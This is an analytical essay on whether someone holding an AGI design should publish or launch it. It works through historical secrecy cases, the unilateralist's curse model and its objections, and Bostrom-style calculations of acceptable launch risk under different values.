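Szilard's list of people to persuade was incomplete. Weart names only two groups that were counting the neutrons from fission early in 1939, in New York and Paris, but Joseph Rotblat was doing similar experiments in Poland. In an interview kept by the National Security Archive, he dated his idea of an atomic bomb to February of that year. Rotblat (1985) recalled that his first reflex was to put the idea out of his mind, like someone ignoring the first symptom of a fatal disease. He told nobody, and any number of others may have done the same. Counting the known holders of a secret would miss such people.

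Rotblat stayed silent until the war began that September. He then confided in colleagues in Britain because he feared that German scientists would build the bomb. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) write in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that in doing so he triggered the British project by himself. That gives him too much credit, since Thomson had approached the government months earlier. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls also sent the government a secret memorandum showing how little uranium a bomb would need.

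Rotblat joined the American project and left at the end of 1944, when, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Rotblat Account*, it had become clear that Germany had no bomb. He later thought he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that America would use the weapon offensively. He had based his decision to speak on a guess about Germany, and by the time he could check it, he could not take back what he had said.

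### The hydrogen bomb and bird flu

American physicists found a practical design for the hydrogen bomb in 1951, and the few governments that knew it kept it secret for nearly three decades. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland worked out the design for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. The staff believed secrecy left nuclear policy to a small security elite and fuelled the Cold War. According to Bostrom and colleagues, they accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa, but thought the gain in public debate outweighed that risk. The American government obtained a court order to stop publication, but dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The article appeared in November.

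Bostrom and colleagues use the case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, though they leave open whether publication was a mistake. Every government that held the secret had chosen to keep it, but one small magazine that judged differently was enough to release it. None of the three countries tested a hydrogen bomb in the years that followed, and India was the first of them to claim a test, in 1998. A country with an outline of the mechanism still needed the materials, the calculations and an atomic bomb to set off the hydrogen bomb.

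The secret had lasted a much shorter time against rival governments. Soviet scientists tested a bomb of a similar design in 1955, four years after the Americans found theirs. For someone with an AGI design, those four years are the better guide to how long secrecy might last, because the people most able to build the system are also the most likely to find the design themselves.

Virologists publicly faced the same choice in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December, a US biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the work. The journals held the papers, and flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments.

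The board had hoped that health officials and other researchers with a good reason could still see the full details, but nobody had a working system for deciding who qualified or for stopping them from passing the details on. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March the board reversed itself after seeing revised manuscripts, though its members were divided over Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

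The details stayed secret for about half a year, until the people who had asked for secrecy ended it. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in September 2011, so other laboratories knew that such a virus was possible, and only the specific mutations remained secret. The pause in experiments, which researchers extended to about a year, may have mattered more than the secrecy, since it gave governments time to write rules for funding such work. No outbreak has been traced to either paper, but that is weak evidence about a risk that was always small in any one year and would do great harm if it came about.

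### A research institute that stopped publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in November 2018 that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep most results inside the institute unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first prominent AI research group to stop openly publishing all of its findings.

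When Nate Soares ran MIRI, its researchers were trying to clear up basic confusions, such as what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal. He didn't claim to have a method for building AGI, but he couldn't predict what else the answers might make possible. One of his comparisons was to interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors and makes a computer's answers more trustworthy without making the computer faster. If insights about alignment were like that, he thought MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. The other was to probability theory, which can't itself recognise a cat in a photograph but helped people invent programs that do. Insights like that might speed up AGI, and it could take years to find out which kind a given result was.

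His other reasons had less to do with danger. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and few outsiders wanted them. Researchers had also noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might turn out to be hazardous, and said they thought more freely in closed meetings where nobody would have to share anything outside. MIRI kept its work secret partly so that it could do the research faster and decide afterwards whether the results were safe to share.

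Soares expected withholding research to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI and its recruits would have fewer chances to try each other out. Outside researchers working on the same problems would lose a collaborator, visitors could offer less criticism, and donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved funding. He thought MIRI could offset some of the damage to recruitment, wasn't very worried about failing to speed up other people's research, and expected MIRI to bear most of the other drawbacks in full.

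At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the research it had mainly wanted to protect had largely failed. A staff member, speaking for himself, later said that a large push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. He was replying to a potential donor who wanted a list of MIRI's projects and results. He said that fear of helping AI developers was not the main reason MIRI doesn't publish a full list, and that MIRI prefers donors who will fund varied experiments without a detailed justification for each.

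When MIRI's policy began, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed it as a source of evidence about the effects of withholding research. It has supplied little, because outsiders can't examine what MIRI withheld. They can't tell whether it would have helped anyone build AGI, or whether a critic could have found the flaw in 2018. Since the approach didn't work, keeping it secret probably prevented little harm, and may have wasted a year or two of effort that open criticism would have saved. MIRI couldn't have known in advance that the approach would fail. A theorist with an untested design is in much the same position, which is a strong reason to show it to at least one capable critic.

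### What AI companies hold back

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 is easier to judge because another team repeated the work. In February 2019 the company described the text generator in a paper but released only the smallest of its four versions. It released larger ones in May and August and the full version in November. Two students at Brown University published a full-sized replica in August, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. They could work from OpenAI's paper because the company had withheld the trained model but published the general method.

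In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That is consistent with the danger having been exaggerated, or with staged release having given people time to prepare. The delay let outside researchers study how to detect machine-written text before the largest model was public, but it gave less protection against anyone able and willing to spend $50,000 to reproduce the model.

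Companies now withhold much more, and competition is usually part of the reason. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to describe the model's size, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety. Anthropic said the same year that it generally didn't publish research that makes AI more capable, because it didn't want to speed up that progress. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding some papers on generative AI for six months and had made approval to publish harder to get, largely to protect its lead.

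The leading American companies still publish safety research and release long reports of test results with their main models. They withhold the weights of their strongest models and most of the training method. Several Chinese developers release their models' weights and explain much more about how they trained the models.

A method can become public even when the company that found it keeps it secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained it. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it said performed about as well as o1 on reasoning tasks, and published the model's weights and an account of its training. DeepSeek had already been working on reasoning, so o1 may not have started the effort, but anyone using o1 could see that the approach worked.

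Ord regards the knowledge that an atomic bomb was possible as one of the bomb's most important secrets. Governments hesitated to spend huge sums on something that might be impossible, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima proved that a bomb could be built.

### How long secrets last

A handful of selected cases can't show how often secrecy fails. People remember these cases because they were dramatic, and several come from a single wartime effort. They also can't include secrets that nobody has uncovered or withheld results that the rest of the field would have ignored.

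They do suggest a plausible range, and the added risk depends heavily on where in that range a design falls. In the earlier example, the launch risk falls by 10% a year and would have come down to 20% by the later launch date. Suppose publication brings the launch forward by as long as the design would otherwise have stayed secret. If that is two months, as when the plutonium route was kept from Germany, publication adds about 0.3 percentage points to the risk. If it is six months, as with GPT-2, publication adds 1 point. If it is five years, roughly how long the graphite measurement stayed secret from Germany, publication adds 13 points, raising the risk from 20% to 33%. That last figure is probably too high for any real design, because builders usually need more than one secret and would still have to wait for the others.

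Very few laboratories were measuring neutrons in March 1939, which helped the plan to withhold results, but one refusal was enough to defeat it. Weart suggests that the French might have found the plan more plausible if someone better known, such as Fermi, Bohr or a leading American scientist, had written to them about it.

The cost of repeating the work made more difference. Two students could rebuild GPT-2, but building an atomic bomb took an industry, and that requirement stopped most would-be bomb makers even after the ideas were public. If an AGI design were expensive to build, secrecy would likewise matter mainly against the few companies that could afford it, and those companies also have the staff most likely to find the design independently. If a gaming computer were enough, secrecy would be almost the only protection, and many more people could test their own guesses.

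Breit's committee worked because its members feared the same enemy and were not competing for customers. Fermi and Lawrence gave up a principle they cared about once they accepted that Germany might benefit. AI developers have no common enemy, and each profits from being first. Breit also promised to print every paper later under its original date, so physicists didn't have to rush into print to get credit. Someone with an unpublished AGI design can get part of that protection by leaving a sealed, dated description with a lawyer. This would secure the credit if somebody else published first, but it wouldn't help a company that wants the revenue.

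## Allowing for others who could also act

Anyone who thinks that publishing an AGI design would do good should wonder why nobody else has published it. Perhaps nobody else has it, but if several well-meaning people do, the unilateralist's curse applies, and whoever publishes has probably overrated the benefits. Rotblat and *The Progressive* may have been examples of the curse. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked whether the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, was another, and pointed out that one scientist in 100 misjudging such a project could be enough for it to go ahead. If each of 100 scientists independently has a 1% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 63%.

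### The model

Bostrom and colleagues imagine N people who all want to serve the common good. Any one of them can carry out an initiative, such as publishing a design. The initiative has a true value V, which is positive if it would do more good than harm, but nobody knows V. Each person forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error. The errors are independent, so knowing one person's error wouldn't help predict another's. Each person acts if their estimate is above zero, and the initiative happens if at least one person acts.

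Suppose that V is negative. A person holds back as long as their error is smaller than −V, because the estimate then stays below zero. Write F(−V) for the probability of that. All N people hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the chance that somebody carries out the harmful initiative is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

In the main example, V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. One person alone acts 16% of the time. The chance that somebody acts is 29% with two people, about 50% with four, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

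The people in this example are unselfish and have no bias toward optimism, since their estimates are too low as often as too high. But whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which rises further above the truth as the group grows, even though the average becomes more accurate.

Having more people who can act helps when the initiative is good. If V is +1, one person acts 84% of the time, and at least one of five people almost always acts. Going from one person to five therefore raises the chance that someone acts by 16 percentage points for a good initiative and by 42 points for an equally bad one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions a hopeful case of this kind, in which a single state finds ways to handle the alignment problem and shares them, and others are likely to adopt them.

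### Correcting for being the most optimistic

Bidders at an auction have a similar problem. The winner is usually whoever most overestimated the item's value, so a sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a person deciding whether to act. That person's decision changes the outcome only if everybody else holds back, so they should assume that everybody else will, and work out what that implies about the others' estimates before deciding.

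A simpler version shows how strong the correction can be. Suppose that good and bad designs are equally common, and that each person's impression of a design, favourable or unfavourable, is right 75% of the time. Someone with a favourable impression and no other information should be 75% confident that publishing would do good. If one other person has an unfavourable impression, that confidence should fall to 50%. If two do, it should fall to 25%, and if four do, to less than 4%.

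Bostrom and colleagues work out the correction for graded estimates. They assume that the values of possible initiatives also follow a bell curve around zero, and that everyone knows this, how many others there are, and that the others are making the same correction. The bar for acting then rises from zero for one person to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. With a bar of 1, the chance that one of four people carries out the harmful initiative falls from 50% to 9%. The chance that a good one, with V at +1, is carried out also falls, from nearly 100% to 94%.

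But one careful person can't lower the group's risk much. If only one of the four raises their bar, the chance of harm falls from 50% to 42%.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose the principle of conformity for people who are acting for the common good and could each act alone. Under this principle, each person should reduce their likelihood of acting alone to the level that would remove the group's bias if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to follow it: deliberating together, adjusting one's own estimate as above, and deferring to the group.

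Deliberation works very well where it is possible. If four people average their estimates and act on the result, they carry out the harmful initiative only about 2% of the time. With an AGI design, however, they may need to keep secret the information they would have to share. A theorist who wants to know why others stayed silent has to find them first, and publicly asking whether anyone has had the same idea would give away part of it. To ask them about a flaw, the theorist would have to describe the design in enough detail for them to recognise it, which could give somebody the piece they were missing.

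People can still compare conclusions without comparing designs. *Why Do Committees Work?* reports an experiment in which each participant received a private clue, sent the others a message with only two possible values, and then voted. The participants sent truthful messages, and the committees decided significantly better than standard theory predicts. Two holders of a dangerous design could safely exchange little more than a yes or no to "would you publish?", so it's encouraging that such small messages helped. But the clues in the experiment weren't dangerous, and the participants knew who was in the group.

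A builder can adjust its own estimate without contacting anyone. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could do the full calculation, since people rarely have a single number for the value of a real decision.

Someone who defers to the group keeps their own opinion but doesn't act on it, or in the slogan Bostrom and colleagues suggest, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would help somewhat, because it brings the chance of harm back to the 16% for one person. A majority vote does much better. In the example with five people, a majority backs the harmful initiative only 3% of the time. People can defer to a law or institution that already settles who decides, or create one if none exists, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, until they could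 discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for the work.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the people able to act may be a skewed group, because those who thought the project was a bad idea may never have developed the ability. With AGI, a vote among the heads of the leading companies would leave out every researcher who refused to join one for fear of what it was building. Including outsiders is awkward because they can't judge a secret without hearing it. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) suggest that the people who hold the secret could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew it.

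### Publishing and building

Publishing fits the model fairly well, because one publication is enough and a second adds little. Deciding whom to count is harder. Others' silence is evidence against publishing only if they would have published had they thought it a good idea. Suppose that four others have the design and that a theorist's own favourable impression is 75% reliable. If all four would have acted on a favourable impression, their silence cuts the theorist's confidence to less than 4%. If each had only a 5% chance of acting on one, in line with the forum commenter's guess, it falls only to 73%. The reasons for the others' silence can therefore matter far more than how many of them there are. A laboratory employee's colleagues may be silent because of their contracts, and a company because it wants to keep its lead.

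N is also usually unknown. A theorist who has never met anyone with the same idea may still be one of twenty, and the number of people able to find or use a design will probably grow as computers get cheaper.

Building needs more money than publishing, so N is smaller unless Byrnes is right that a gaming computer would be enough. But the model fits building less well, because it assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever carries it out, while a launch by a careful developer may be much safer than one by a careless developer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes "benevolent preemption", in which a developer believes that its rivals' safety measures are worse than its own and concludes that it has a duty to be first. If five developers each believe that they are the safest, at least four of them are wrong. The one who most overrates its own safety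 relative to the others has the strongest reason to hurry, so the curse also affects developers' judgments of who is safest.

But a builder can reduce the errors by testing the system between building and launching it. If testing halves the errors, the chance that at least one of four developers launches a system with V at −1 falls from 50% to 9%. This is the same improvement as from the higher bar, and the developers hardly ever hold back a system with V at +1. This is a good reason to treat building and launching as separate decisions, and to reassess before each one who else could act and why they haven't.

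Developers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because they hire from the same universities, train similar systems and run similar tests. If half the variance of the errors is common to everyone, the chance that one of five people acts wrongly is about 41%, compared with 58% if the errors are independent. If everyone makes exactly the same error, it is 16%, as for one person. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make agreement less reassuring, since voting can't correct a mistake that all the voters have made. One reply to the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a large majority that takes its opinion from a single guru. That majority has only one independent judgement, so a smaller group of people who follow different gurus and still agree may deserve more weight. A company that wants a second opinion should therefore look for somebody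 with different training and tests.

The model's other big omission is self-interest. A theorist who wants credit, or a company that wants revenue, may overrate the public benefit of going ahead, or do so knowing that the public will lose. Taking other people's silence into account corrects neither fault. Commercial rivalry creates a separate problem by changing how long a developer can wait.

### When one person can block something good

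The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's agreement, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Suppose an agreement to delay a launch is good, with V at +1, but takes effect only if five developers all sign. The chance that at least one refuses is 58%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, although many vetoes reflect national interests as well as honest disagreement.

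The correction reverses when one person's refusal would stop a plan. That person should ask why everyone else supports the plan and view it more favorably as a result.

People who share an AGI design privately have to choose between these two dangers. If any of five readers may publish it, the most enthusiastic one decides for all. If publication needs all five, one over-cautious reader can block something that safety researchers badly need. A simple majority publishes a harmful design 3% of the time and blocks a good one equally often. Requiring four votes out of five cuts the chance of a harmful publication to 0.3% but blocks a good one 18% of the time. That may be acceptable, because the group can vote again next year on a withheld design but can't take back a published one.

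### Objections

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society already manages the problem in many areas. A chemist whose computer search turns up a possible malaria drug should pass it on even if it might have side effects, because the later stages of drug development exist to find them. Most people who start companies are probably wrong about their prospects, but a market economy benefits when they try.

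Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, for poorly regulated areas and for new technologies, and he says future AI combines all three. So on his account, people should make the correction for an AGI design. Nothing like a drug trial is required before a reader with a large computer can act on a forum post. A company's own safety reviewers might provide such a check before a launch, but only if they can stop it.

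Another objection is that people who defied their peers have often turned out to be right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* holds that unilateral action does far more good than harm in most areas, with the exception of weapons technology. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access presumably thought leaking it was wrong, so a vote among them would have stopped him.

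Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that the curse was a useful counterweight, but that this is less true of scientists now that originality wins prizes. In the 2013 version, they also consider that centuries of scientific boldness might have been one big bet on progress that succeeded by luck. These replies are reasonable but hard to test. A better reason not to rely on history here is that no historical record could include a mistake that killed everyone.

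The Ellsberg case shows that the principle can protect the wrong people. Bostrom and colleagues concede in the 2013 version that it could help already powerful groups act together, as when a mafia cartel survives because none of its bosses defects. An employee who knows that a company is secretly building AGI, and who wants to warn the public without revealing the method, is closer to Ellsberg than to *The Progressive*. A vote among colleagues would be a poor guide for that employee, who would do better to imagine how the people exposed to the risk would vote.

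*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* raises a more technical objection, based on work on juries by Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998). Rational people who share a goal would realise that their choice matters only when everybody else has stayed silent, so they would hold back even if their own impression was favourable. But if everybody always held back, silence would reveal nothing about the others' impressions, and each person would be right to trust their own again. The solution is for each person with a favourable impression to act only some of the time or, if they have graded estimates, to act only when their estimate clears a higher bar.

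The post's example has 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time and who consider both kinds of mistake equally bad. Its method gives these results:

| How the 15 people decide | Chance that a harmful design comes out | Chance that a good design stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own impression | 98.7% | almost none |
| Each acts on a favourable impression 15% of the time | 43% | 18% |
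| One person decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Rational people therefore avoid near-certain disaster, but if they can't communicate, they still do slightly worse on average than if they had let one member of the group decide. The objection corrects a common overstatement of the curse and strengthens the case for a group decision.

### How people behave in experiments

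*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites two studies on whether real people make this correction. Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000) found that people in experimental juries did respond to the logic of unanimity, and Hendricks and colleagues (2003) found that firms' bidding in federal auctions was impressively rational.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested the curse itself, with less comforting results. It reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Some presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, or lawyers and judges. In others, members of the public played games for money. Everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would help.

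Going by their own information, participants often imposed an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, which sometimes led them to pass up an event that looked good. The first tendency was usually stronger, so they acted too often. Fear of responsibility reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

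In *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the fifth experiment, Baldava describes a game in which a reward was equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opened A unless at least one member insisted on B. Each member got a private clue with a stated chance of being right, between 51% and 100%, and chose in advance how strong a clue for B had to be for them to insist.

Under those rules, the best bar for everyone to use is about 67% with two people, 74% with three, 89% with ten and 98% with a hundred. Baldava approximates the participants' behaviour with an average bar of 76% in a group of three and 78% in a group of a hundred, and about four points higher when the reward is a dollar instead of a cent. If those approximations are close, people in very small groups were about as cautious as they should have been, and people in large groups hardly raised their bar. Someone who knows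 that only two others hold a design may need little extra caution, while someone who could be one of fifty probably needs much more than feels natural. Publishing an AGI design is very different from playing a game for a dollar, though, and fear of blame might be much stronger, or ambition might outweigh it.

### Working through a decision

Someone who is inclined to publish or build can apply all this roughly, without the full calculation.

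1. Write down how likely it is that going ahead would do good, before thinking about anyone else. Suppose that a theorist says 80%, or odds of four to one.
2. Estimate how many others could do the same thing. Include people who may have found the design independently, and count people who rely on the same evidence or adviser as one.
3. Ask why each of them has held back, and what they may know. Someone who never considered the question, or who would have kept quiet whatever they thought, provides no evidence.
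4. Lower the odds for the rest. If their judgement is about 75% reliable, divide the odds by 3 for each person who would certainly have acted on a favourable view, and by 1.4 for each who had an even chance of doing so. With three people of the latter kind, the theorist's 80% falls to 59%.
5. Compare the result with what is at stake. If a mistake would do twice as much harm as a success would do good, the theorist needs to be more than 67% confident, so 59% isn't enough.
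6. Look for a group decision, whatever the arithmetic gives. Begin with yes-or-no answers and general reasons, agree on a voting rule before anyone describes the design, and include somebody who has no stake in going ahead.
7. If there is nobody safe to ask, imagine the vote, and include people who would bear the risk but could never have built the system. Hold back if the result is unclear, and set a date to look at the question again.

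## How much confidence to require when no rival is close

A builder whose nearest competitor is years behind can take its time deciding whether to launch, but it needs an absolute threshold for acceptable risk. It could set one by weighing what a launch would gain against what it might destroy, by borrowing the limits that regulators set for nuclear plants and aircraft, or by requiring the agreement of the people at risk. Depending on the method and the assumptions, the highest acceptable launch risk ranges from 97% to less than one in a million.

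### Now or never

Bostrom starts with people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a superintelligence that worked as intended would develop medicine good enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the builder must launch today or never, and a failed launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

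(1 − r) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any launch risk below 97%. If success would add only 20 years of life, the condition becomes (1 − r) × 60 > 40, and the limit falls to 33%.

Bostrom's calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise under these assumptions. It leaves out how people would share the gains and whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much as their next one. He told a critic on the forum LessWrong that he didn't mean to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also said that counting only existing people may be part of a more complicated view, but isn't the view he would endorse all things considered.

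The critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that r can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years is as good as taking a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first option monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. Both are reasons to prefer the gamble, but anyone who wants humanity to continue has a strong reason to prefer the option with survivors, and a calculation based on expected years of life leaves that reason out.

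### When waiting reduces the risk

A builder without a close rival can wait while researchers make the system safer. How long it should wait depends on what it wants to protect.

Suppose first that it wants humanity to survive, and that a successful launch would end the background hazard. Bostrom cites a minimal model of this kind by Binder (2021). If the builder waits T years, humanity has to survive both the wait and the launch. With a launch risk of r₀ today, falling at the rate λ, the chance of that is

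e^(−hT) × (1 − r₀e^(−λT))

Waiting slightly longer reduces the launch risk at the rate λr. It also exposes humanity to the background hazard h, but this matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is h(1 − r). The builder should wait while the gain exceeds the cost and launch when they are equal, at λr = h(1 − r). Solving for r gives the highest launch risk worth accepting:

r* = h/(h + λ)

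If h is 0.1% a year and λ is 10%, r* is about 1%. A builder that starts with a launch risk of 50% needs about 39 years to reduce it to that level.

Now suppose that the builder wants to maximise the years that existing people can expect to live. Write m₀ for their yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m₁ for the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. If the launch comes after T years, life expectancy is

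(1 − e^(−m₀T))/m₀ + e^(−m₀T) × (1 − r)/m₁

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. For those still alive, another year of waiting adds one ordinary year of life and λr/m₁ expected years from the lower launch risk. It costs m₀(1 − r)/m₁, because some people who would have benefited die first. Setting 1 + λr/m₁ equal to m₀(1 − r)/m₁ gives

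r* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ)

With λ at 10%, the break-even risk of misalignment is about 19%. At that risk, a year's delay gains 27.2 years through greater safety and one year of ordinary life, which equals the 28.2 years it loses through deaths. A builder starting from a 50% risk would wait about 9 years to reach it. A builder concerned with humanity's survival therefore needs 99% confidence in alignment, and one concerned with existing people's life-years needs 81%.

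Some forum readers complained that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that it was, somewhat. For a builder that can wait, a higher figure would hardly change the threshold. If success made people immortal, m₁ would be zero and the threshold would rise only from 19% to 20%. But if success added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to about 7% and the wait would lengthen to 20 years.

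Under the formula, slower safety progress raises the launch risk that existing people should accept. If λ, the rate of that progress, is only 1% a year, they should accept a risk of up to 69%, so a builder facing a 50% risk should launch at once. Bostrom finds that with no progress at all, an immediate launch maximises life expectancy even at a risk of 95%. The logic is sound, since waiting gains nothing if the system never gets safer. But it rewards neglect, because a company that spends little on safety lowers λ and so raises the risk it may take. The λ in the formula should therefore be the rate that a serious effort could achieve, whatever the company actually spends.

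A serious effort to reduce the risk could cost a great deal and still be worthwhile. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the fact that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger would come within two decades, spending 5% of national income every year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% is justified even without counting future generations. In a draft of the paper, Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

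If extra spending doubled λ to 20%, a builder concerned with existing people's life-years would wait 8 years instead of 9 and launch at a risk of 11% instead of 19%. A builder concerned with humanity's survival would wait 23 years instead of 39 and launch at a risk of 0.5%. Faster safety research therefore shortens the wait and lowers the risk, so it is a better use of a long lead than just waiting.

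### Discounting, risk aversion and better lives

People often value a benefit less the later it comes. A discount rate of 3% a year adds 0.03 to the denominator of the life-years formula, which lowers the threshold to about 16% and lengthens the wait to 12 years. Discounting reduces the value of the distant centuries of extra life but barely changes the weight given to the danger of dying soon.

If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as it is now, the threshold rises to 26%. Bostrom points out that however good that life would be, a builder using the 3% discount rate shouldn't accept a risk above about 35%, because a better future also makes it more important not to lose it. Once the difference in quality is large enough, discounting starts to favour an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

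Risk aversion makes people more careful. Few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom uses estimates from health economics to model this, with each additional year of life adding less value than the one before. Combined with the discount rate and the doubled quality of life, this assumption brings the threshold to about 21% and the wait to about 8 years.

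Jones (2025) finds that risk aversion can matter far more when the benefit is wealth. He considers AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. If each doubling of a person's consumption is worth the same to them, they should accept a risk of 33%. Under the more risk-averse assumptions he tries, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, because people who already live well gain little from consuming more and would rather have more years to enjoy what they own. But if AI would also halve death rates, even his most risk-averse people should accept a risk of about 25%, because they care only about their total risk of dying, whether from AI or from a disease such as cancer.

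A high threshold for existing people therefore depends mainly on the hope that AGI would make them live much longer. Several forum critics asked why they should wait for AGI when better medicine might extend their lives without it. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a much longer delay, and he models a sharp fall in death rates, but, as one critic complained, he never estimates how likely such treatments are. He replied that progress on longevity has been slow and that few people have signed up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. If medicine developed without AGI doubled the 40 more years that people can expect to live, the threshold in the simple formula would fall from 19% to about 10%, and the wait would be nearly 16 years.

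The acceptable launch risk also varies widely around the average. By the same formula, someone with ten years left to live should accept a risk of about 50%, and someone with 60 years left only 14%. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait. But a forum reader doubted that these people would get the treatments. If only 3,000 billionaires lived to 1,400, average life expectancy would rise by a few hours, and almost no launch risk would be worth taking. A builder that uses the 19% figure is therefore assuming that nearly everyone would get the treatments, and should be able to explain how.

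Another reader objected that death isn't the worst outcome, because an AI that obeyed a few powerful people might let them keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The formula can account for this. If a failed launch would be as bad as a successful one would be good, it counts as minus 1,400 years and the threshold halves to just under 10%.

### Future generations

These calculations count only people who are already alive. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if every worthwhile life counts equally, whenever it is lived, the interests of future people outweigh everything else. A civilisation that spread through space could support an enormous number of people for billions of years. Delaying that by a few decades would lose a negligible fraction of what extinction would lose. By his estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more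 than 10 million years.

But a builder can't wait for 10 million years, because the background hazard would almost certainly destroy humanity first. For someone who accepts the 2003 argument, that hazard is the only real drawback of delay, so the 1% threshold for humanity's survival is the relevant one. That threshold depends heavily on the annual hazard, h, which nobody has measured. It is about 0.1% if h is 0.01%, and about 9% if h is 1%.

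Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that leaving out future generations is very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. But Bostrom anticipated the conflict in the earlier paper, where he wrote that someone who cares only about existing people must balance the danger of a catastrophe against the danger that those people will die of old age before technology can save them. He quantifies that trade-off in his 2026 paper.

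The two goals can be compared by following one builder that starts with a 50% launch risk, under the assumptions used so far (h at 0.1%, λ at 10%, no discounting):

| Launch risk required | Wait | Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch | Life expectancy of people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 50% | 700 years |
| 19% | 9 years | 80% | 899 years |
| 5% | 23 years | 93% | 765 years |
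| 1% | 39 years | 95% | 545 years |

Requiring 95% confidence in alignment instead of 81% raises humanity's chance of survival by 13 percentage points and reduces existing people's life expectancy by about 15%. Requiring 99% adds only about two more points and shortens each existing person's life expectancy by another 220 years. Someone who cares about both humanity's survival and existing people's life expectancy should therefore require far more than 81% confidence, but needs to put great weight on future people to insist on 99%.

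One forum reader reached a similar result by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If launching now carries a 20% risk, and that risk falls by 10% a year, they should wait 11 years instead of 8 months. The risk would then be about 6%, and they could still expect to live for 1,008 years.

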